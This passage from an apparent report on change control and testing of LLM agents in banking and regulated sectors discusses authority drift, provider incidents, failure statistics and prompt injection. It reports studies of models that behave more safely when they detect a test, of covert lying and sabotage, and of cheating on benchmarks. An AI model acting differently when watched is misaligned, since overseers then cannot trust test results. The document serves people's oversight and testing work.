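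Many companies objected to the exclusion. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that respondents wanted a risk-based approach that considered the intended use and how critical it was, instead of a categorical ban on a particular technology. The EMA began to reassess its position and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The industry has a fair point that a language model's risk depends on what it does and who checks its work. But inspectors can easily check compliance with a ban, whereas a risk-based rule would need an agreed way to show that an agent is safe enough, and the draft does not provide one for language models.

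### US government systems

US federal agencies approve systems through a process called authorisation to operate. Staff classify a system by the harm that a security failure could cause, then choose safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and put them in place. An assessor checks the safeguards. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can refuse to authorise the system.

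Two of NIST's controls deal with later changes. CM-3 is the basis for the configuration control board described earlier, and CM-4 requires staff to analyse how a change would affect security and privacy before they make it. For high-impact systems, NIST adds tests in a separate environment. NIST's guidance counts a change as significant if it is likely to affect a system's security or privacy substantively, and the authorising official may then need to review the system again.

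Both controls can cover an agent, but the analysis is difficult. An engineer can usually work out which connections a new firewall rule will allow, but nobody can reliably predict how one new sentence in an agent's instructions will affect its response to a hostile email. Staff would have to run the agent to find out. CM-4 allows that but does not specify how many times to run it. SP 800-53 has a separate control on penetration testing, but it does not set tests specific to language models.

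Agencies that use commercial cloud services also rely on FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies those services. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting cloud companies notify the government of significant changes instead of asking permission (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). FedRAMP had reasoned in an earlier draft, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, that an authorisation already includes authority to make most changes that benefit customers. Requiring permission can also delay security repairs.

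The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), make the company classify each significant change:

- A routine recurring change follows the lightest rules and, in an earlier version, needed no formal notice.
- An adaptive change is the default for significant changes that fit none of the other classes.
- A transformative change alters the service more deeply. The earlier draft required companies to consult their agency customers first.
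- A change to the service's certification class needs a new assessment.

FedRAMP's treatment of adaptive changes could leave an agency with an untested agent. An earlier version of *Significant Change Notifications* required companies to notify customers within ten business days after finishing such a change. Suppose a benefits agency has an agent that handles 2,000 cases a day, and its cloud company classifies a new model version as adaptive. The agent could then handle 20,000 cases before the agency heard about the new model. The agency could ask for earlier notice in its contract. Another version of the document also allows FedRAMP to require a company under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes, but that is a response to a known problem.

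NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through control overlays, which select and adjust existing controls for a particular kind of system. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents working together. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST had not finished an overlay for agents by December 2026, and the only annotated outline it had released covered predictive AI. An agency approving an agent at that time still had to decide for itself how to apply the general controls.

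### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's approach is closer to the FDA's. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

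Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles a predetermined change control plan, but it does not clearly fit most agents. The card-dispute agent's model does not learn from its cases, so a new version from its supplier seems to fall outside the exception. The broader definition of a substantial modification might still help, since a provider could plan for model updates in the first assessment, but a general intention to install whatever the supplier releases is hardly a plan for a particular change.

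The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still in preparation in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider therefore has some reason to release an agent early and to describe later changes as minor.

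Many agents will not be high-risk. The card-dispute agent probably isn't, because it decides refunds rather than whether somebody can have credit. But according to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A bank could not safely assume that an agent falls outside the category because it only collects the information for a credit decision.

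A deploying organisation can also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A bank that bought a credit agent and gave it new tools might become responsible for the conformity assessment. Before approving the tools, the bank's change advisory board can ask whether they would substantially modify the system.

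The EU AI Act is more explicit about attacks than most other rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It does not set a number of attacks to try or an acceptable failure rate. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists separately, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so a high-risk agent can reach a hospital or public body without an independent tester attacking it first.

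The table compares the rules as they stood in late 2026, with draft and future rules marked as such.

| Setting | Who approves | What triggers re-approval | Must someone test behaviour under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device | The FDA | A change outside the agreed plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | The FDA reviews cybersecurity evidence, but has no settled test for language-model agents |
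| Hospital agent outside the device rules | The hospital | Whatever the hospital's change process covers | Only if the hospital or another law requires it |
| EU drug manufacture | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | A change that affects the validated system or its use | No agent-specific test; the draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from critical uses |
| US federal system | The agency's authorising official | A change likely to affect security or privacy substantively | It depends on the controls the agency applies; NIST has no finished overlay for agents |
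| Cloud service for US agencies | FedRAMP certifies the service; each agency authorises its own use | A change of certification class; most other significant changes need at most notice or consultation | General security assessment applies, without a settled test for agents |
| High-risk AI system in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider for separately listed uses; often an outside body for regulated products | A substantial modification | The system must resist attack, but the Act sets no particular test or pass mark |

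## Changes in behaviour that no change record shows

Re-approval rules work only if somebody knows about the change. Nobody at the bank opens a change record when a provider alters its model without notice or a merchant rewrites a document the agent reads.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) calls one form of this problem authority drift. The agent becomes able to do more, or needs less approval to act, while its model, code and list of software components look unchanged. The cause might be a broader credential, a modified tool description or a new tool that can write data. An agent can also start to use its existing authority differently, which is harder to spot because its permissions don't change.

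### Who can change each part

The table covers each part of the agent configuration and any other agents the agent exchanges work with. The third column is a judgement based on how release processes define a change, since nobody seems to have surveyed what firms do for each part.

| Part | Who can change it | Would someone normally open a change record? | How behaviour could shift |
|---|---|---|---|
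| Model version | The provider, or the bank if it controls upgrades | Yes for an upgrade the bank chooses; often not for a change behind the same model name | The agent skips a check it used to make |
| Instructions | The bank; the provider, for text built into its product | Usually for a rewrite; perhaps not for a small wording edit | A line about style affects decisions |
| Tools and their descriptions | The bank, its suppliers and operators of outside tool servers | Yes for a new tool; often not for a reworded description | The agent picks another tool or uses a new option |
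| Permissions | The bank's access administrators | Usually, but perhaps as an access request that nobody links to the agent | The agent can open more accounts or make larger payments |
| Memory | The agent, and anyone whose messages it stores | No | A false note affects later decisions |
| Retrieved documents | Customers, merchants and the bank's document owners | Only for the bank's controlled documents | The agent follows outdated or hostile text |
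| Connected agents | Other teams or companies | Perhaps, but in the other owner's records | The agent acts on answers of a different kind |

A language model reads tool descriptions to decide when and how to use each tool. These descriptions are easy to overlook because conventional software ignores them. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) treat them as part of the prompt. They found that vague descriptions led customer service agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, to enter wrong inputs and call tools at the wrong time, so Nubank's descriptions also explain when not to use a tool. A supplier that edits its tool descriptions could delete the sentence that stops an agent from refunding the same payment twice.

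A tool can also change while the file that names it stays the same. If the file doesn't fix a version number, the agent may load a newer version the next time it starts. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, found 409 set-ups (15.4%) that either did not fix a software version or approved some commands in advance. The rate was 24.5% among set-ups that declared outside tool servers. The study did not estimate how often these settings cause harm, and banks may configure their agents more strictly than programmers do.

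Some systems rewrite their own instructions. Ge and colleagues describe SkillForge, which diagnoses an agent's failures, edits its instruction documents and saves the result as the next version. They found no separate test that the new version had to pass first. In a bank, such a system would create changes that no staff member had requested, so nobody would have a reason to open a change record.

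### Changes made by the provider

A provider can replace the model, or change the software and hardware that run it, while the model name a bank uses in its requests stays the same.

A model that is better overall can still lack a useful behaviour its predecessor had. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model looked up customer information before replying only if the instructions told it to, whereas GPT-4.1 had done so without being told. Nubank fixed this by adding one instruction, and Gupta and colleagues report that the GPT-5 version then did better on every measure except conciseness. The card-dispute agent could fail in the same way by deciding a refund without looking up the transaction.

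Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, used simulated customers to test possible replacements for GPT-5.2 in Nubank's card-management agent. With the model they later chose, failures to collect the right information fell from 3.6% to 0.4%, and incomplete conversations fell from 37.6% to 22.6%. But failures on an information-retrieval check rose from 2.4% to 35.2%. Because Nubank had chosen to make the change, it was able to revise the instructions before it tried the new model on real customers. A bank cannot do this if its provider changes a model without notice, and APRA found limited evidence that firms' contracts dealt with model updates.

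Providers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made the answers of its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. These were a provider's incidents, but any organisation using the affected services could have met them:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August.
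- On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, and its models occasionally produced text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in reply to an English question.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

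Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test can still end in the right answer. The scores were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between hosting platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's change to the traffic.

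Anthropic announced in its status page post *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. The card-dispute agent would have handled 76,000 cases in that time. If the fault had affected 0.8% of them, about 16 customers a day would have received an answer from a wrongly configured server.

The risk also depended on where an organisation bought access. The first fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Two banks with the same model name in their change records could therefore have had very different exposure, so a useful record would also name the hosting service.

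A bank's own tests might not have caught the faults either. In the experiments described earlier, scores from identical agent runs varied by at least two percentage points. If each test used one request, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would lower a score by at most 0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from that variation. Anthropic reported worse answers and did not report any change in how its models responded to attacks. Still, a provider that took weeks to explain a visible loss of quality could also miss a small change in resistance to prompt injection, which users are less likely to notice.

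A bank that buys a finished agent faces another source of change, because the provider also controls the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that affected its coding agent and related products, but not customers who called the models directly. In one, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every later turn, so the agent remembered less and less of why it had chosen its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Testers who run each case from start to finish without a break would miss a bug like this, because it appears only after a session has been idle, as when a customer answers a bank's email the next morning.

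### Changes made through text

In another of those changes, on 16 April, Anthropic added a single instruction telling the coding agent to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A reviewer at a bank could easily have treated the instruction as a matter of style.

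An attacker can also add text. In July 2025, someone got a malicious instruction into a release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding agent that programmers install in their code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the project's build system held an access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used it to add what AWS calls malicious code to the public source code, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS then revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0.

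According to AWS, the malicious code reached users but changed nothing in customers' systems because a syntax error stopped it from running. The error was luck, so the outcome is not evidence that AWS's release controls worked, or that customers' controls would have stopped the instruction if it had run.

To a customer, version 1.84.0 would have looked like a routine update from a trusted supplier. Many firms approve such updates in advance as standard changes, or let them install automatically. A check that the file came from AWS would also have passed, because AWS had released it.

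Configuration files carry a similar risk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind the same coding agent. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. Reviewers who assume these files contain only harmless settings would miss such commands.

### Comparing the running agent with the approved one

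A bank can find many unrecorded changes by comparing the fingerprints of the running agent and the one it approved. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. AWS published the fingerprint of version 1.84.0 with its bulletin. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same method to agent definitions kept in a central registry.

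The procedure has five steps:

1. List every part of the agent configuration, including the hosting service, model settings and exact tool versions. Memory and retrieved documents change with every case, so for these the bank lists the permitted sources and who can write to them.
2. Fingerprint each part separately, to show later which one has changed.
3. Store the list and fingerprints in the change record, next to the test results that apply to them.
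4. Compare them with the live system whenever the agent starts, and at least once a day. The bank should fetch tool descriptions from the tool server itself, because its own copy may be out of date.
5. Decide whether each difference needs no review, a re-test or a new approval. Until then, run the approved version or pause the agent.

Dutta and Moharir tested the comparison step on the records of 13 open-source agents. They introduced 33 changes, such as added tools, broader permissions, disabled logs and missing approval steps. Their software detected and correctly classified all 33. But they made the changes in the same fields that the software compares, so the result only shows that the method works when the record is accurate. If an agent had an undeclared permission, the software would not have detected a change to it.

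Connected agents need a further step, because a change to one can affect others whose files stay the same. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes recording which parts depend on which, so that a change to one part flags everything that relies on it. If the card-dispute agent consulted a fraud-checking agent, new instructions for the fraud checker would trigger a review of both. The proposal comes with working software for three agent frameworks but has no track record in a regulated firm.

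The bank can't fingerprint a hosted model, because it never has the model's files. It can record the model's name and version, negotiate a right to advance notice of changes, and regularly rerun a fixed set of cases. A clear shift in the results should count as a change even if the provider has announced nothing. The bank can instead download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer publishes, and fingerprint its own copy. It then has to run the model properly itself. Nubank's simulations, for example, caught one set-up that lacked the component for reading the model's tool requests.

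A bank could start sorting the differences with AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, although AWS sells agent software and the guidance recommends AWS's own evaluation product. It puts minor wording edits and logging changes in the lowest tier, with automated checks only. New tool integrations, structural changes to prompts and changes to model settings also need a colleague's review. Model changes, new categories of tool, greater autonomy and changes to safeguards need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

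The lowest tier is the weak point. AWS reserves it for edits that can't materially alter behaviour, but Anthropic's limit on reply length shows how hard that is to judge by reading. A stricter rule would ask whether the model reads the changed text and whether the agent gains any authority:

- **No review:** changes that the model never reads and that don't affect its tools, data or safeguards, such as the colours of a staff dashboard.
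- **Re-test:** any edit to text that the model reads, a change to its settings, or a new version of a tool with the same functions. The change goes ahead if the results stay within limits that the board has already agreed.
- **New approval:** a new model, broader permissions, a tool that can do something new with money or data, a weaker human check, a new connected agent, or a new source that outsiders can write to.

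The re-test has to include attacks. AWS lists security scans and behavioural tests among its automated checks but doesn't specify that any of them should try to manipulate the agent.

### The refund tool gains a payout option

Suppose the supplier of the card-dispute agent's refund tool releases a version that adds a "change payout account" option. Before this release, every refund went back to the card used for the payment.

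Under ordinary rules, this could be a standard change if the bank approves the supplier's updates in advance. Otherwise it would probably be a normal change with a low risk rating. The old functions still work, the £200 limit is the same, and staff can reinstall the previous version. If the tool's own login could already edit customer records, the permission list would stay the same too. A tester would check that the option changes the account correctly and pass it.

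Reviewers could disagree about where the update belongs in the AWS tiers, too. It adds a function to an existing tool, so one reviewer might put it in the middle tier while another treats it as a new category. AWS also suggests that low-risk changes can be approved automatically when an approver doesn't respond in time, so the update could go live without anybody reading it if someone rated it low risk.

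Giving the agent an option to send refunds to a different account should need a new approval, because it changes who can receive the money. Somebody who tricks the existing agent can only get a refund sent to the card that made the payment. With the new option, a fraudster writing in a customer's name could have that customer's refund sent to another account. If the tool saves the new account details, other payments from the bank might also go there, and the £200 limit would not cover them. Reinstalling the old version would not restore the customer's details. The agent could also change the account without any attack, for example when a customer mentions a new one in passing.

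The fingerprint comparison would show that the tool's description and options had changed, and the update would go to the board under the rule about new uses of money. The board could approve the new version with the payout option disabled for the agent, and leave account changes to the bank's existing procedure for checking identity.

Nubank made a comparable change in the fourth version of its card-delivery agent, adding tools to look up and update a customer's registered delivery address, which can determine where a replacement card goes. Alcobaça and colleagues compared four versions on five measures, including failures in reissuing cards and in checking customers' input, and the fourth version did best overall. None of the five measures covered attempts to divert a card. The simulator also answered tool calls with invented results, so this stage did not test the agent's effects on Nubank's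 real systems. Nubank may test for fraud separately, but a board could not tell from these scores whether the address tool was safe to approve.

### Whether re-approval would stop all work

One objection to re-approving every prompt edit is that teams edit prompts constantly, so their work would come to a halt. Nubank produced five versions of its card-management agent in 22 days, and a board that met once a fortnight would be unable to keep up. AWS warns that requiring human sign-off for every change encourages people to bypass the process, which would leave the bank with even less accurate records.

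The objection holds for board approval but is much weaker for automated re-tests. Nubank's simulator completed a batch of 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average. Most of the work is in preparing the tests. Alcobaça and colleagues spent most of their engineering effort connecting the simulator to the agent, and Gupta and colleagues needed a few hundred expert-labelled examples to build an effective automated evaluator. Once the tests exist, the board can approve a class of wording edits in advance, much as the FDA accepts planned changes to a medical device.

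Opinions differ on how much to re-test after a prompt change. Gupta and colleagues argue that changing one step of a routine does not require a test of the whole prompt. After its 2026 problems, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its coding agent's system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to a bank. The company's limit on reply length did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and a test of that line alone could have missed the harm.

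Staff also have to deal with the alerts. Ge and colleagues describe a four-month pilot in which a tool called AgentEval produced eight alerts about real regressions, 12 borderline ones and three false alarms. That is little more than one a week, which one team could manage. At the same rate, a bank with 100 agents would get about 130 a week. The bank could reduce the load by testing several wording edits together, but if a test failed, staff would have to remove the edits one by one to find the cause.

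## What a passed test shows about rare failures

An agent can produce different results on identical runs. When a bank re-tests its agent after each change, a single pass therefore shows that the agent can get the case right, but not how often it will get it wrong.

### What software tests check

Software teams normally use four kinds of test:

- A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself, for example that the refund tool rejects a payment of £201.
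- An integration test checks that parts work together, for example that a refund reaches the payment system and appears in the customer's transaction history.
- A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to find out whether something that used to work has broken.
- An acceptance test checks whether the finished system meets the needs of the people who asked for it. Disputes staff might give the agent 50 old cases and compare its decisions with their own.

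These tests still work well on the ordinary code around the model. The £200 limit is a fixed rule, so a few attempts just above and below it are enough to check it. But an acceptance test that runs each case once shows only one of the decisions the model might make about the same claim.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more runs where results vary or mistakes would be serious. It also reports task success, compliance with rules and attempts at prohibited actions separately. A combined score could hide a few unauthorised payments among thousands of correct replies.

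Repeated runs also make regression tests more useful, because one new failure after a prompt edit may be chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent completes them every time, sometimes or never. It compares set-ups using McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. Suppose a bank runs each case ten times before and after an edit. Twelve cases that always passed now fail at least once, and three that had failed at least once now always pass. If the edit made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the bank would have good reason to hold the edit back.

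### How many clean runs a bank needs

Suppose the agent does something dangerous in a fixed share of cases, p, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

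The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the card-dispute agent's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that fails in 1% of runs would pass all 300 about 4.9% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 runs aren't enough to show that.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate, with 2,000 cases a day |
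|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 5 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 every 50 days |

The last row represents 150 days of the agent's normal work. At the speed of Nubank's simulator, 300,000 test conversations could take up to three weeks if the batches ran one after another. The bank could run batches at the same time, but a person or a program would still have to judge every result. The provider might also change the model before the tests finished.

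One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The bank would presumably fix the cause, but doing so would change the agent configuration, so the earlier clean runs would have tested a slightly different agent. Rerunning only the failed case would show whether the fix worked there, but not whether it had caused a problem elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they catch only half of the dangerous actions, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of 2%. They could easily miss that many if they look only at the ledger, which doesn't show why the agent paid.

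### Failing once and succeeding every time

A low failure rate per case can still make a failure likely over many cases. The chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that fails in 1% of cases has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 cases. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the card-dispute agent would be almost certain to fail at least once in a year of 730,000 cases.

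Researchers use the same formula to measure success with pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k from recorded runs as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. A bank could count failures in the same way. If an agent failed in two of 20 runs, about 45% of the possible groups of five would contain a failure. But if it never failed, the estimate would be zero for any k up to 20, so the bank would also need the upper bound.

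Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can try several times and keep the best answer. A bank can't do this with refunds, because each attempt can pay out money. It needs the agent to succeed every time, which researchers measure with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports both measures for agents doing simulated business work, based on 507 tasks with 20 runs each:

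| Model | At least one success in 20 runs (pass@20) | Success in all 20 runs (pass^20, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.81% | 11.75% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average single-run success, at 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%. A bank that chose a model by its average score could miss a more consistent one. These figures measure only whether agents finished their tasks, not how safely they behaved.

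### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n bound is too optimistic when test cases resemble each other. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports an older result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in the τ-bench benchmark on a single attempt, and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the failures must have clustered in some tasks while the agent was reliable on others.

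Suppose a bank gets its 300 runs by testing ten emails 30 times each. It learns a lot about those ten emails but little about the next one a customer sends. In the extreme case, where the agent always passes or always fails a given email, the bank has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. Asking a language model to write 300 versions of the same complaint could cause a similar problem.

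*One Success Isn't Reliability* allows for this by treating each task and its 20 runs as one unit. GPT-5.2's average success rate was 46.28%, with a 95% interval of 43.12% to 49.44%. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have made the interval about a third as wide and the result look much more precise than it was.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of input in the test. If one live email in 20 comes from a customer's own AI agent and the test set contains none, the card-dispute agent could fail on all 100 of those emails a day despite a perfect test record. Similarly, a test that ends after one email can't show how the agent handles the twelfth message of an angry exchange. OpenAI recommends that tests reflect both the mix and the length of real runs.

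The same caution applies to a provider's safety results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

The bound is least useful when somebody is searching for the failure. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent pay an invalid claim. Ordinary customers may never write it, and random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. The 63% figure could also be too low for an attacker, who can learn from each refusal and change the next email. A bank can't infer the success rates of deliberate attacks from clean runs on ordinary cases, so it has to measure them separately.

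### When the model recognises a test

More runs won't solve the problem if the model behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change its behaviour. Suppose the card-dispute agent recognises half of its tests and always behaves safely in those. Only about 150 of its 300 clean runs are then useful, which raises the upper bound on its failure rate to 2%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean runs would put no bound on its failure rate with real customers.

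Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on reducing covert actions such as lying and sabotage. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described a rise in models' spontaneous awareness of being tested, from 1–2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. The percentages compare different models, so they don't show how much of the rise came from the training method.

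Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models did. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

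Anthropic also looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Apollo used a different measure, so the difference between its 20.6% and this 43% isn't a trend.

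Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A bank would need this estimate to adjust a test result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in that model modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as helping with misuse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test built to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did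 the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

The best comparison with real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which examined six models on an OpenAI safety test and in similar real situations. The test checked whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They voiced a belief that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

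The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook genuine warnings for an attacker's text. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference to the success rate, but naming the correct objective raised it substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the sample of six models was small.

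A bank's tests could therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. This doesn't mean that the agent is plotting against the bank, and the tests are still useful because a dangerous action in a test shows that the agent can take it. None of these studies tested bank agents, and an agent may be less likely to identify a routine dispute over £30 as a test than a scenario built to tempt it, if the test data look real.

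*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists ways to reduce the problem, including making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing models' awareness of being tested. A bank that uses a hosted model can do little about the model itself, but it could make its tests more realistic by using anonymised customer emails and making sure that names, dates and transaction records agree. However, Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models can detect inconsistent tool responses in simulations based on real conversations, and that newer models may recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier ones. The bank would therefore need to recheck its test set whenever it moved to a new model.

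The bank could also compare how often the agent takes common actions, such as looking up a transaction before deciding a refund, in tests and in live work. A large gap would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative. The bank can't compare failures this way if they are too rare to measure.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method for predicting rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of tests. It starts with how likely each input is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A 2% chance that an email causes an invalid refund is a warning, even though the agent would usually pass a single test with that email.

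In the card-dispute example, the bank would estimate this chance for each of perhaps 1,000 emails and fit a curve to the highest values. It would then use the curve to predict how many of the 730,000 emails that arrive in a year would have a chance above a dangerous level. The study's preferred method, Gumbel-tail, uses a statistical distribution that describes extreme values.

The forecasts worked well in every setting the researchers tried, including for behaviour frequencies above thresholds that no test input had crossed, but their accuracy depended heavily on the choice of curve. A common alternative, the log-normal distribution, moderately underestimated the extreme values and so severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur. A bank with a clean test record would have few ways to tell which curve suited its agent.

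The frequency experiments predicted the probability of particular keywords, because the probabilities of full outputs tended to be too small. A harmful refund can depend on a series of tool calls, so success with keywords is only indirect evidence that the method would work for an agent. Without access to the model's output probabilities, the bank would also have to run each email many times. Measuring a 1 in 1,000 chance for a single email would take thousands of runs, which would use up much of the saving.

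A forecast also can't correct for an unrepresentative test set, because it extrapolates from the inputs the bank chose. It would not predict how the agent would behave after a model update or when an attacker writes the emails. A forecast of frequent failures would be a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast of few failures would be much weaker evidence that the agent was safe.

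## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

Deliberate attacks need separate tests. The card-dispute agent is open to prompt injection whenever it reads a customer's receipt, because the receipt could contain an instruction to approve an invalid claim or to email the customer somebody else's transactions.

This is the indirect form of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent in conversation.

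### Why the agent can't reliably tell data from commands

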